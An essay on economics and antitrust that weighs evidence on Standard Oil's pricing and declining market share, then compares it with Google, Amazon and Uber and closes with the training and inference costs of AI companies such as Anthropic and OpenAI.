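Standard tried again in the autumn of 1880. New York's official price, which brokers based largely on Standard's asking price, rose from 9⅜ to about 12 cents despite weak demand. By mid-November other sellers were accepting 10 to 10½ cents. American kerosene exports fell from 365 million gallons in 1879 to 286 million in 1880, while crude exports rose from about 28 million to nearly 37 million. Tarbell blames Standard's prices for the change, but the price rise can explain only part of the fall in kerosene exports, because it began only in September and, according to a trade report she quotes, foreign stocks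 were already large.

She concludes that these episodes taught Standard that very high prices shrink the market and attract competitors. A Standard official, Benjamin Brewster, told federal investigators that the company "can never afford to sell goods dear", because people would go back to tallow candles. The Bureau's figures fit this account, since the yearly margin never again reached 7 cents.

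Tarbell overstates her case, however, when she says the margin did not fall by a fraction of a cent between 1879 and 1889. The Bureau's averages show a drop from 6.05 cents in 1879 to 5.14 in 1887. Her claim holds only if we start from the lowest point of 1879 instead of that year's average. Customers got some of the savings from pipelines and by-products, though perhaps not much.

### Lower prices abroad, higher prices at home

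In 1889 Standard's trustees reported that the margin had narrowed by 0.3 cents per gallon of crude refined. They said this had saved consumers $2.7 million, and credited the combination of so many companies under one management.

Tarbell credits competition. In 1888 a German firm based in New York built large storage depots at Rotterdam and Bremerhaven and allied itself with independent American refiners. Russian oil from the Caspian had also begun to reach Western Europe. It was a minor threat at first, and in 1890 the American consul at Rotterdam put Russian shipments to the main continental ports at less than a tenth of American ones. But Russia's exports of petroleum products rose from 210 million gallons in 1896 to 428 million in 1901. By 1903 China was buying more oil from Sumatra than from the United States.

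Standard fought hardest on price in 1893 and 1894, when independents were shipping oil to Europe through their own pipelines. The export margin fell to 3.2 cents per gallon in 1894. The barrel itself cost about 2.5 cents per gallon and refining half a cent, which left almost nothing for transport. Standard still earned 11.6% on its net assets that year because it made money on by-products and on oil it sold at home.

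American buyers had fewer alternatives than foreign buyers. Jones gives the margin on water-white oil, the better grade that most Americans burned, as 9.2 cents in 1882 and 9.3 cents in 1905. The export margin fell from 5.55 to 3.90 cents over the same period. Barrels had become more expensive, so the two domestic figures are not exactly comparable, but the export prices have the same problem. The gap between the domestic and export margins grew from about 3.7 to 5.4 cents while foreign competition was increasing.

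### Why the price depended on the town

Prices inside the United States varied even more. Standard needed about a quarter of a cent a gallon for a 10% return on its refineries. According to Fetter's extracts from the Bureau's report, the same return on its wagons and other marketing facilities required another 0.4 cents, for a total of about 0.7 cents. If Standard lowered its price by that much, a competitor with the same costs that had been earning a 10% return would make no profit.

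The Bureau compared prices for December 1904 after subtracting freight. Each pair below had similar refining costs. Prices are in cents per gallon.

| Cheaper place | Price | Dearer place | Price | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern California | 7.2 | Northern California | 12.4 | 5.2 |
| Ohio | 8.5 | Arkansas (part) | 13.7 | 5.2 |
| Delaware | 7.7 | Florida | 12.8 | 5.1 |
| Worcester, Massachusetts | 7.5 | Boston | 10.8 | 3.3 |
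| Augusta, Georgia | 8.2 | Atlanta | 10.9 | 2.7 |

Marketing costs differed by no more than three quarters of a cent between most large cities. Standard carried oil several hundred miles from its refinery near San Francisco to Southern California, where there were several independent refineries, and sold it there for 5 cents less than it charged near its own refinery.

Independents may have chosen places where oil was already cheap to supply, so a low price near a competitor does not prove that the competitor caused it. Prices before and after a competitor arrived are better evidence. Tarbell reports that Standard was charging 9.5 cents in New York City when Pure Oil, a company formed by independent oilmen, sent three delivery wagons there in March 1896. Along the wagons' route, Standard cut its price to 8 cents within a week, 7 cents in April and 6 cents by December. Crude fell by only 0.4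 cents between March and April. John Archbold of Standard replied that the average price across the New York area had fallen much less, from 7.98 to 7.31 cents. Both sets of figures could be right if only customers along the route got the largest cuts.

Such gaps could last because a shopkeeper in Atlanta could not easily buy oil in Augusta. Standard delivered most of its kerosene to shops by tank wagon, which was cheaper and cleaner than using barrels, and its competitors sold too little to run wagons in many towns.

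McGee accepted that Standard charged different prices in different places, but denied that this showed predation. On his account, Standard was charging whatever earned the most in each market. Economists express the most profitable price in terms of elasticity, the percentage by which a firm's sales fall when it raises its price by 1%. If P is the price, c is marginal cost and e is the elasticity, then

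(P − c) ÷ P = 1 ÷ e

Suppose it costs Standard 6 cents to supply a gallon anywhere. In a town with no other seller, buyers can only use less oil or switch to candles, so the elasticity of demand might be 2 and the most profitable price 12 cents. In a town with a competitor, customers can easily switch sellers. If the elasticity there is 6, the most profitable price is 7.2 cents. The gap is almost 5 cents, as in California, but Standard makes a profit in both towns.

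McGee is right about the logic, and even the lower prices probably covered Standard's costs in most places. Cincinnati had the lowest price of the large cities the Bureau listed, at 6.4 cents. Tarbell estimated that in January 1903 an independent refiner could supply New York for 6.4 cents at most, and Standard for about a cent less. If costs in Cincinnati were similar, an independent there would have broken even while Standard made a profit.

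Tarbell obtained a page from one of Standard's ledgers that covers more than a dozen delivery stations in one state in October 1901. Most of the stations made a profit of about half a cent to more than 3 cents a gallon. One sold at a loss, and an independent dealer had been trying to win customers there.

The price gaps are weak evidence of predation but strong evidence of monopoly pricing. Where buyers had no good alternative, Standard earned several times the 0.7 cents it needed. If several efficient firms had been able to deliver to every town, they could have taken those customers by charging less.

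### Were consumers better off with one large refiner?

A dominant company can benefit its customers if its costs are low enough to make up for its higher profits. The Bureau found that Standard's cost advantage in refining, including better yields from each barrel, was probably no more than a quarter of a cent a gallon, and at most half a cent. Consumers would have lost no more than that if the better independent refiners had done the refining instead.

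Standard earned $61.6 million in 1904, or 21.7% of its net assets, according to government figures in Jones. A 10% return would have been about $28 million. If Standard made four fifths of the country's refined products, the $33 million above that came to about 1.8 cents a gallon. Several refiners with costs half a cent higher could have charged 1.3 cents less and still earned 10%.

This is a rough estimate. Some of Standard's profit came from crude oil and pipelines, so in a competitive market part of the 1.3 cents would have gone to well owners as higher crude prices. The calculation also assumes that independents could use pipelines as cheaply as Standard did. If each firm had built its own line, some of the saving would have been spent on duplicate pipes.

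Standard has a better case in its early years. It earned only 10.5% on net assets in 1884 and 11.0% in 1885, so competition could hardly have lowered prices much by reducing its profits. Its return averaged about 15% from 1882 to 1895, then rose to an average of 26% from 1896 to 1906.

Profits were therefore much higher in the later years, even though Standard's market share was shrinking. The most likely explanation is that Standard preferred high prices to a high share. The Bureau noticed this in New York and Boston, where Standard let independents sell a little oil instead of cutting its prices to stop them.

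Suppose a firm sells 90 of the 100 units in a market. If it makes a profit of 1 per unit, it can keep all its customers and earn 90 a year. If it raises its price to make 3 per unit, it earns 270 in the first year but loses 2 units of sales to competitors every year. After twenty years it sells only 50 units, but it still earns 150 a year. A firm that expects this may let its share fall even if it could prevent it.

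### How competitors gained ground

Williamson and colleagues estimate that Standard had 90 to 95% of American refining capacity in 1880, 82% in 1899, 70% in 1906 and 64% in 1911, the year of the breakup. The industry's refined output more than doubled between 1899 and 1909. If production followed capacity, Standard's own output still rose by about 80% in that decade, while its competitors' output grew several times as fast.

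Standard's share fell mainly because of new oil fields. In the late 1870s almost all the crude that refiners used for kerosene came from Pennsylvania, where Standard controlled the pipelines. By 1911 California and the mid-continent region around Oklahoma and Kansas produced two thirds of the country's crude. Standard still handled 78% to 90% of the crude from the three main eastern fields, but those fields supplied only 28% of the country's total. It handled 44% in the mid-continent region, 29% in California and 10% on the Gulf Coast.

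Standard had lost market share this way before. The Bradford field in Pennsylvania expanded so quickly around 1880 that even Standard could not build pipes and tanks fast enough to take all the oil. The surplus supplied the Tidewater Company and the firms that later combined as Pure Oil. Standard later recovered some of its share, partly because it moved quickly into the next large field, at Lima.

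Standard did not do the same on the Gulf Coast after the great Texas oil discovery at the turn of the century. Texas was already suing Waters-Pierce, Standard's marketing affiliate. Gulf crude also yielded little kerosene, and Standard's managers expected to do better in California and the mid-continent region. Gulf Oil and the Texas Company (later Texaco) grew out of the Texas field, and Sun Oil expanded there from Ohio. About twenty other firms avoided the cost of a refinery by leaving Gulf crude in the sun until the lightest parts evaporated, then selling the rest as fuel.

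Changes in what people bought also helped the newcomers. The table compares Standard's share of sales with each product's share of the total value of refinery output.

| Product | Standard's share, 1899 | Standard's share, 1906–11 | Share of refinery value, 1899 | Share of refinery value, 1909 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kerosene | 85% | 75% | 67% | 45% |
| Gasoline and naphtha | 85% | 66% | 14% | 19% |
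| Lubricants | 40% | 55% | 12% | 19% |
| Fuel oil | 85% | 31% | 7% | 17% |

Standard lost the most market share in fuel oil, which railroads, ships and factories bought in place of coal. Gasoline mattered less before the breakup than people often suppose. In 1909 cars used only about a quarter of the gasoline sold in the United States, and kerosene was still worth more than twice as much as gasoline to refiners. But because sales of fuel oil and gasoline were both growing, a new company could find customers without first taking them from Standard's kerosene business.

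Russian exports limited what Standard could charge for much of its output, because about 55% of American kerosene went abroad in 1904. They did not directly reduce Standard's share of American refining.

### What changed after the breakup?

Because Standard's stockholders received the subsidiaries' shares, the new companies all had the same owners at first. According to Jones, the Federal Trade Commission, then a new government agency, investigated the gasoline market in 1915 and found that eleven former Standard companies had divided the country among themselves, almost entirely along state lines.

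The division into territories made little economic sense in Ohio. Standard of Ohio supplied the south of the state from a refinery in the north, although Standard of New Jersey had a refinery just across the border at Parkersburg, West Virginia. When one Standard company shipped gasoline into another's territory, it sold to that company instead of competing with it. The Texas Company, by contrast, sold gasoline in 32 states and in ten of the eleven Standard territories.

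The commission blamed common ownership. A small group of investors owned 55% of Atlantic Refining and more than half of nine other former Standard companies. The former Standard companies still sold about 65% of the country's gasoline, almost the same share as before the breakup, and competitors generally followed their prices.

The price of gasoline rose from 9.5 cents a gallon in October 1911 to 17 cents in January 1913, according to the Cato Institute article. Kerosene became slightly cheaper. Rising demand from motorists probably explains more of the increase than the breakup does, because Americans bought nearly three times as much gasoline in 1914 as in 1909.

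Investors did not expect the new companies to earn less. Rockefeller's fortune grew from about $300 million at the time of the judgment to more than $900 million by the end of 1913. According to the Cato Institute article, Reksulak and colleagues tested several explanations in 2004, including rising demand for gasoline and the possibility that investors had undervalued the old company, but the evidence supported none of them. Whatever the cause, the shares would probably not have risen so much if investors had expected the breakup to start a price war.

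### Did other trusts keep their share?

Many industries followed Standard's example. Lamoreaux counts about 1,800 firms that disappeared into nearly 160 combinations between 1896 and 1904. By a conservative estimate, about a third of these combinations began with more than 70% of their market, and half with more than 40%. Few had as large a share as Standard.

Keeping market share was harder. The largest combination, the United States Steel Corporation, made 66.3% of the country's steel ingots and castings in 1901, its first year, and 54.7% in 1910. Jones reports that its output grew by 60% over the period, while its competitors' output grew by 154%. Its share of several finished products also fell, with steel plates and sheets, for example, dropping from 64.6% to 48.0%. The corporation lost share even though it bought several competitors during these years.

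U.S. Steel had some of Standard's advantages. It held about three quarters of the usable iron ore around Lake Superior, the industry's main source, and owned the two most important ore railroads. But investigators found no evidence that it received rebates, and competitors testified that it did not try to ruin them. Most witnesses in the government's lawsuit said the leading independents turned ore into steel at about the same cost as U.S. Steel.

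U.S. Steel also kept prices high when demand fell. In November 1907, after a financial panic, its chairman Elbert Gary invited the makers of at least 90% of the country's iron and steel to the first of a series of dinners. Gary urged them not to cut prices, and committees from various branches of the trade then met to maintain the agreed prices. These arrangements also protected U.S. Steel's competitors, which used that protection to expand.

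Jones suggests that U.S. Steel may have given up sales to keep prices high, or avoided growing because it feared a lawsuit. He also considers the simpler explanation that combining so many steel companies had not made them much more efficient. These explanations are compatible, since a firm with no cost advantage would have had to give up most of its profit to stop its competitors from growing.

The American Snuff Company, part of the tobacco trust, still made 96.5% of the country's snuff in 1910, so decline was not inevitable. Standard's record falls between American Snuff's and U.S. Steel's. Its share of refining capacity fell about 10 percentage points from 1880 to 1899, then another 18 points by 1911. The second decline was slightly faster than U.S. Steel's. Standard was unusual in how slowly its share fell before 1899, when most of the country's crude oil still came from fields where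 it controlled the pipelines.

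## Do software and internet firms win through lower costs?

Standard Oil had to buy and ship more crude for every extra gallon of kerosene it sold. A software company writes a program once and can then copy it for almost nothing. Most of its costs are fixed, so its average cost keeps falling as it gains customers.

Suppose two companies each spend $50 million developing similar programs, and each copy costs 10 cents to deliver.

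| Cost per customer | 10 million customers | 1 million customers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost | $5.00 | $50.00 |
| Marginal cost | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Average cost | $5.10 | $50.10 |

The smaller software company's average cost is almost ten times the larger one's, while in refining a typical rival spent at most 22 to 47% more than Standard. But the smaller company has already spent its $50 million, so it gains from any sale above 10 cents. A price war can stop it from earning back its investment, but can't easily make it close unless it also has large running costs, such as wages for programmers who write updates.

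The fixed cost is a bigger obstacle to a company that has not entered the market. If the larger company charges $6, a newcomer matching that price needs about 8.5 million customers to break even. If it can win that many, its average cost will not be far above its rival's. Its prospects therefore depend mainly on whether customers will switch.

A rival often can't win users from an internet firm by charging less. Google Search and Facebook are free to users, so a rival could undercut them only by paying people to use its service. Advertisers do pay. *A New Gilded Age?* (Rincon Cruz, 2021) compares net profit margins for early 2021. Walmart, which grew through aggressive pricing much as Standard did, kept about 2% of its revenue, while Google kept 30% and Facebook 36%. A rival with similar running costs could charge advertisers much less and still make a profit, so low prices probably don't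 protect these companies.

### Advantages that come from customers

A product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Suppose people value a messaging service at 1 cent a month for each friend they can reach on it. If 90 of someone's friends use one service and 10 use another, the larger service is worth 80 cents a month more to that person. It could charge 79 cents more and keep the customer, even if both services cost the same to run. The smaller service would be just as valuable if all the friends moved together, but each of them has a reason to wait for the others.

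Switching costs are the money and trouble it takes to change suppliers. A household could burn another company's kerosene in the same lamp, but a business that has built its computer systems around one supplier may need months to move them.

User data mostly helps a company improve its product, because the company can see what people choose and adjust the product accordingly. The data can also give it a cost advantage, since a rival without it may have to spend more to reach the same quality. Default placement, which makes a product the one people get unless they change a setting, helps a company reach customers without making its product any cheaper or better.

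| Advantage | What it changes | Nearest equivalent at Standard Oil |
|---|---|---|
| Development cost spread over more users | Seller's cost | Research on removing sulphur |
| Dense delivery network | Seller's cost | Tank wagons in towns where it sold a lot of oil |
| Data from users | Mainly quality, partly cost | Monthly comparison of its refineries |
| Network effects | Value to each user | None |
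| Switching costs | Customer's cost of leaving | None of importance |
| Default placement | Rivals' access to customers | Control of pipelines |

### Google Search: better results and paid defaults

When Google started in the late 1990s, several free search engines already existed. Vaheesan (2026) says in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that Google overtook AltaVista, HotBot and Lycos because it gave better results on a cleaner page. Vaheesan works for an institute that filed briefs against Google, so he had little reason to praise it.

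The government's lawsuit concerned how Google kept its position. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search, where it handled about 90% of American queries. He also called Google the industry's best search engine.

Mehta found that more queries make a search engine better. If people keep skipping the first result and clicking on the third, the engine can move the third one up. The extra queries matter most for rare searches, which a small engine may never have seen. One analysis at the trial covered 3.7 million different phrases that people had typed into Google or Microsoft's Bing. Of these, 93% had been typed only into Google and 4.8% only into Bing. Google argued that extra data brings diminishing improvements, which is probably true of common searches but much less so of rare ones.

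Google also paid Apple and other makers of phones and browsers to make its search engine the default. These payments came to $26.3 billion in 2021, nearly four times as much as all of Google's other costs specific to search. About half of American queries went through the defaults these contracts covered. Bing, the default on Microsoft's Edge browser, handled about 80% of searches there, far above its share elsewhere, which suggests how much a default can matter. But people who keep using Edge may like Microsoft's products more than most, so the default may not explain the whole difference.

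A small search engine would find it hard to outbid Google to be the default on a phone. Suppose Google earns $30 from 1,000 searches and pays the phone maker a third of it, $10. A rival with fewer advertisers might earn only $15 from the same number of searches, so it would have to pay two thirds of its revenue to match Google's offer. Without the default, the rival gets fewer searches, so it has less data for improving its results and attracts fewer advertisers. It will then be no better able to match Google's next bid.

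Standard did something similar when it paid well owners extra for crude in areas that a competing pipeline reached. In both cases, the payments raised the dominant firm's costs but deprived a rival of the volume it needed.

Google argues that phone makers choose it because their customers prefer it, and that bidding for a contract is a form of competition. On appeal it argues that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). This defence explains why Apple might choose Google, but it doesn't explain as well why Google spent so much more on placement than on running its search engine. Apple may have bargained hard, but Google is unlikely to have paid so much if it had expected nearly all users to choose it anyway.

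Mehta's September 2025 remedy in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025), let Google continue sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. Both sides appealed, and the government wants the higher court to uphold the verdict but reverse the decision on revenue sharing, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states are asking the court to ban Google from paying to be the default search engine. Otherwise, they argue in a filing quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct".

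The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026, so the payments may still end. Vaheesan reports that Judge Leonie Brinkema, in a separate case about advertising tools, declined in September 2026 to make Google sell its advertising subsidiaries.

### Amazon: warehouses, Prime and low profits

Amazon has more in common with Standard, because it moves physical goods. If a van and driver cost $400 a day, each parcel costs $2 to deliver when the van carries 200 to one neighbourhood, but $8 when it carries 50. The Bureau of Corporations noted that tank wagons, too, were economical only where a company sold a lot of oil. But a small online shop can use a carrier that fills its vans with orders from many shops, just as a small refiner could buy cans from a specialist.

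Amazon also earns a much higher margin on computing than on retail. Rincon Cruz calculates that in early 2021 Amazon's retail business had an operating margin of 4.9%, while Amazon Web Services, which rents computing power to other businesses, had a margin of 30.8%. The computing business brought in an eighth of Amazon's revenue but almost half of its operating profit. Rincon Cruz treats Amazon Web Services as software, but it also needs expensive data centres, so its high margin can't come only from software being free to copy.

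*Amazon's Antitrust Paradox* (Khan, 2017) makes the best-known argument that Amazon became dominant by selling too cheaply. Lina Khan wrote it as a law student and later led the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce competition law.

Khan starts with Amazon's willingness to give up profits for growth. Its founder, Jeff Bezos, wrote in his first shareholder letter that the company would put growth first because scale was central to its business model. Through 2013, Amazon made a profit in just over half of its quarters, yet investors kept supporting it.

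Khan's main example is Prime, a membership that offered unlimited two-day delivery for $79 a year when it began in 2005. By one estimate, each member cost Amazon at least $90 in 2011, including $55 for shipping and $35 for video, for a loss of at least $11 per member. Khan also cites an estimate that Amazon lost $1 billion to $2 billion a year on Prime. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, since a loss of $11 on each of the 63 million members that analysts counted in 2016 comes to only about $0.7 billion.

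According to Khan, the courts' test for predatory pricing misses this strategy because recoupment can be hard to see. A company with many lines of business can lose money on one and earn it back on another, or from the independent sellers who use its website. She notes that Amazon's shares traded at more than 900 times yearly earnings. Investors evidently expected much larger profits later, even though recoupment would have been almost impossible to prove in court.

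Khan proposes either reviving older competition rules, which were based more on market structure, or treating dominant platforms as common carriers. A common carrier must serve everyone on fair terms. That duty would have required Standard to carry independents' oil through its pipelines at a reasonable price.

Khan's critics doubt that Amazon was selling below cost. Truth on the Market's *Is Amazon Guilty of Predatory Pricing?* (2019) asks where the money to cover such losses would have come from. Investors or Amazon's computing business could have supplied it, but a company that sold most goods slightly above cost and spent the proceeds on expansion would also have thin profits. Khan herself describes heavy spending on warehouses and trucks.

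Prime could also have paid for itself through extra sales. If Amazon made 5% on its retail sales, a member who bought an extra $220 of goods a year would have covered the $11 loss. In that case Prime was more like a shop's free car park than a price war, and Amazon would not have needed to raise prices later to recover the loss.

Khan's other examples of predation are e-books and diapers. Amazon cut its diaper prices by up to 30% after the owner of Diapers.com refused to sell, then bought the company in 2010. This looks like the American Tobacco "plug war", in which low prices made rivals cheaper to buy.

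*The Flawed Analysis Underlying Calls for Antitrust Reform* reviews both examples and concludes that Khan has not shown Amazon's conduct to be anticompetitive. It draws on the theory of two-sided markets, where a company serves two groups and may sensibly charge one of them very little because that group attracts the other. Federal investigators had already examined Amazon's e-book prices for predation in 2012 and found "persuasive evidence lacking."

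In a 2018 review for Econlib, the economist David Henderson complains that Khan repeats Tarbell's account of Standard's price cutting without mentioning McGee. The omission is serious in a history of predatory pricing, though McGee's findings do not settle what happened at Standard, let alone at Amazon. Henderson concedes her point about the share price, but as one of his readers objects, investors might have been expecting large sales and low costs instead of high prices.

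Khan says Amazon was exempt from sales taxes for its first fifteen years, which made it 8 to 10% cheaper than physical shops. Like a railroad rebate, the exemption let Amazon charge less without being more efficient. She adds that Amazon undercut other shops by more than that percentage, so the exemption explains only part of the price gap.

### What is the government accusing Amazon of?

The FTC sued Amazon in September 2023, under Khan, but the case is mainly about prices that are too high. *Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026) describes a motion in which the FTC says that until 2019, Amazon's contracts banned sellers from offering lower prices elsewhere. The FTC also says that since 2015, when Amazon has found a seller's product cheaper on another site, it has removed that seller's offer from the Buy Box, the part of the page where customers usually click to buy.

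Suppose a seller needs $13 for an item after fees. If Amazon's fees are $7, the seller charges $20. The seller could charge $17 on a new marketplace that takes $4, but it would then lose the Buy Box and many of its sales on Amazon. It will probably charge $20 on both sites and keep the extra $3, so the new marketplace can't use its lower fees to attract shoppers.

The South Improvement contract had much the same effect on railroads that gave discounts to outsiders. Under both arrangements, a supplier that offered someone else a better deal lost money on its business with the dominant firm.

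The FTC and the states suing with it claim that Amazon's rules cost American consumers more than $11 billion a year. Amazon says the rules protect customers' trust, and a shop does have an ordinary reason not to promote a product that customers could buy for less elsewhere. That reason is weaker if the rules also raise prices on other sites.

Judge John Chun let the case go ahead in 2024 but dismissed a few of the states' claims, according to Fortune (2024). He has set the trial for 29 March 2027 and will decide the case without a jury. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* describes a dispute over whether to keep that date, because Amazon also faces a trial in California. In August 2026, the FTC (2026) and 22 states filed a separate suit accusing Amazon of secretly inflating its advertising prices.

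The FTC alleges that Amazon punishes sellers for charging less elsewhere. Amazon would have little need to do this if its costs were so low that no rival could match its prices. Granitz and Klein applied the same reasoning to Rockefeller, who tried to stop the railroads from giving discounts to independent refiners. The FTC has yet to prove its allegation, but it is consistent with Amazon having real cost advantages and not relying on them alone.

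### Did Uber earn back its losses?

Uber can add a user for almost nothing but has to pay a driver for every ride. For years its fares did not cover its costs. Rincon Cruz puts its losses at close to $1 billion a quarter, and argues that investors were right to fund them because strong network effects would keep competitors out while Uber earned the money back.

Uber's network effect comes from shorter waits. More passengers attract more drivers, and with more drivers, one is more likely to be nearby. If free cars are scattered at random, the average distance to the nearest one falls with the square root of their number, so four times as many cars cut the average wait in half.

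| Free cars in a city | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 100 | 8 minutes |
| 400 | 4 minutes |
| 1,600 | 2 minutes |
| 6,400 | 1 minute |

Ride-hailing companies have much weaker network effects than messaging services. A company with a quarter of its rival's cars always makes passengers wait twice as long. Many people would care whether they waited 4 minutes or 8, but few would pay much to wait 1 minute instead of 2. Drivers and passengers can also use both companies' apps, and a newcomer can start in a single city.

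Rakuten Intelligence, which tracked customers' receipts, found that the average price of an Uber or Lyft ride in the United States rose 92% between January 2018 and July 2021. A shortage of drivers during the pandemic caused part of the increase, and people may also have been taking longer trips.

A higher fare alone doesn't show that Uber is recouping its past losses. Suppose a ride costs $15 to provide and Uber charged $10 for several years. If it raises the fare to $15, passengers pay 50% more, but Uber only breaks even on each new ride. To start recouping its earlier losses, it has to charge more than $15 and keep its customers.

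Uber's annual reports show operating losses of about $29 billion from 2016 to 2022, followed by operating profits of $1.1 billion in 2023 and $2.8 billion in 2024. By the end of 2024, it had earned back about 13% of those losses. The losses came partly from cheap rides, but Uber also spent heavily on food delivery, self-driving cars and shares for its employees. The later profits also include earnings from food delivery and some ordinary return on investment. On these figures, Uber had stopped subsidising rides but was far from recouping the earlier subsidies.

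McGee's argument against predation fits Uber better than it fits Standard. Uber and Lyft hired from the same pool of drivers, so Uber had no large cost advantage, and a company that loses money on every ride loses more if it provides more rides. Bolton and colleagues' theory that a rich company can outlast a poor one does not apply well to Uber either, because its rivals also had rich investors. Lyft survived, and Uber sold its Chinese business to its competitor Didi in 2016 and its south-east Asian business to Grab in 2018, taking a stake in each buyer. Price wars in oil often ended in a sale too, but Standard was usually the buyer.

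### Do dominant technology firms stay dominant?

Some scholars think digital dominance reinforces itself, because users attract more users and their data improves the product. Others think better products regularly displace even the largest technology companies. A 2019 Cato Institute paper supports the second view with examples of companies that people once considered unbeatable.

Its clearest example is the social network Myspace. In early 2008 Myspace had 73% of visits to social networks, and one journalist had asked whether it would ever lose its monopoly. By the end of 2009 its share had fallen to 30%, while Facebook grew. Myspace lost 43 percentage points in about two years, whereas Standard's share of refining capacity fell by about 30 points over three decades.

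Network effects may explain why social networks can lose users so quickly. When people leave, the network becomes less useful to those who remain, so more of them leave. Kerosene remains just as useful to a refinery's remaining customers when others buy elsewhere.

The phone maker Nokia lost despite its lower costs. It sold about 430 million phones in 2007, roughly as many as its next three competitors combined, and the German magazine *Der Spiegel* reported that this volume let it make phones more cheaply than they could. Apple's first iPhone cost much more than Nokia's best model, but buyers came to prefer the iPhone's software and apps.

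Some of the other examples are weaker because the companies' market shares weren't close to Standard's 90%. The grocery chain A&P had almost 15,000 shops in 1935, but the five largest chains together had only about 26% of the market. Nokia had about 40% of its market. The list also leaves out dominant firms that lasted, so we can't use it to estimate how often such firms lose their position.

Google's history supports both positions. It displaced earlier search engines through quality, and then kept its lead for much longer than they had. Rincon Cruz puts its share of searches at 80 to 90% in 2011 and 92% in 2021, although these figures come from different sources. Google stayed on top while people moved from computers to phones, the sort of change that ruined Nokia. But it was paying to be the default search engine on those phones, so its record can't show whether data and quality alone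 would have protected it.

Amazon's advantages should fade more slowly than Myspace's, because a warehouse stays useful when some customers leave. They should also be easier for a large retailer to copy, since it already owns warehouses and trucks. A&P ran about 70 factories and more than 100 warehouses by 1929, and still lost to supermarkets that better suited shoppers with cars and refrigerators. But it first filed for bankruptcy in 2010, so a large retailer can take decades to fail.

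Uber is the weakest evidence that dominance reinforces itself. It spent billions on cheap rides and became the largest company in its American market, but Lyft survived. Self-driving taxis could threaten both companies, because an owner of driverless cars does not need to attract drivers.

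## What does AI cost to build and run, and do prices cover it?

AI companies are more like Uber than an ordinary software firm, because every use of the product costs them money. They pay once for training, the computation that creates a model, and then pay for the chips and electricity used in inference, the computation that answers each request.

Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, write the two costs as formulas:

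training cost = 6 × n × d ÷ E

inference cost = 2 × n × t ÷ E

Here n is the number of weights, the values inside a model that training adjusts. The company trains the model on d tokens (pieces of text a few characters long) and later processes t tokens for customers. E is the number of arithmetic operations a dollar buys.

Training cost does not depend on t, the number of tokens the model processes for customers, while inference cost rises with every token. The two are equal when t is three times d, the number of training tokens. A company that trains a model on 20 trillion tokens will have spent as much on inference as on training once the model has processed 60 trillion tokens for customers. The formulas leave out salaries, data and failed experiments, which add to the fixed cost.

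Requests also differ greatly in size. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile for investors, lists the price of Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's Claude models, as $4 per million tokens it reads and $20 per million it writes. At those prices, a 1,000-token question with a 500-token answer costs the customer 1.4 cents. An AI agent that reads 2 million tokens of code and writes 100,000 costs $10.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI spend

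The best figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, and from an amendment a week later. The table draws on Sacra's account of these filings and on Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Anthropic, 2026 | January–March | April–June | July–September |
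|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Computing, for training and inference | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| All other costs, including staff | 3.0 | 5.0 | 7.7 |
| Operating profit or loss | –1.7 | 1.0 | –0.6 |

Anthropic spent 72 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing in the first quarter, 48 cents in the second and 58 cents in the third. Its other costs in the third quarter included $2.0 billion for company shares it gave to match employees' donations to charity. Excluding that charge and staff pay in shares, its operating margin was 15%, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

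Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104.0 billion for the nine months, but most of it is unrelated to the cost of AI. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) explain in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that $94.3 billion of the loss came mainly from loans that will turn into shares. Those shares became more valuable, and accounting rules count the increase as a loss.

The third-quarter operating loss came largely from renting computers at short notice. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on these rentals, about half its computing bill, and says they cost "significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. If they cost 50% more, for example, Anthropic paid an extra $1.7 billion, without which it would have made an operating profit of $1.1 billion.

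Less is known about OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal saw figures that OpenAI gave its investors, and the Chinese news site 金融界 summarised them in *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). OpenAI's revenue for July to September was $10.0 billion and its operating loss was $10.9 billion, not counting another $2.6 billion of pay in shares. It spent $2.09 for each dollar of revenue, compared with about 85 cents at Anthropic on a similar measure.

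OpenAI had lost $1.50 per dollar of revenue in the previous quarter, so its loss per dollar had fallen. But its costs rose by about $4 billion between the two quarters, while its revenue rose by only a little over $3 billion.

Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites leaked accounts that put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing.

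### A profit on answers and a loss overall

A company can make money on every answer and still report a large loss. Suppose it spends $1 billion training a model, which then brings in $3 billion and costs $1.5 billion to run. The company earns a 50% margin on inference and a profit of $0.5 billion over the model's life. If it spends $4 billion training a successor in the same year that it sells the first model, it reports a loss of $2.5 billion for that year.

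AI companies and their investors find this reassuring because each model has paid for itself. But a company that skipped the next model would soon lose customers to rivals that didn't, so training is more like replacing a refinery every year with a more expensive one than like building one once.

Anthropic's spending on inference, the computing needed to serve customers, can't have exceeded its total computing bill. The table shows its margin after inference costs, assuming inference made up different shares of that bill.

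| Share of computing used for inference | Margin, April–June | Margin, July–September |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 52% | 42% |
| Three quarters | 64% | 56% |
| Half | 76% | 71% |

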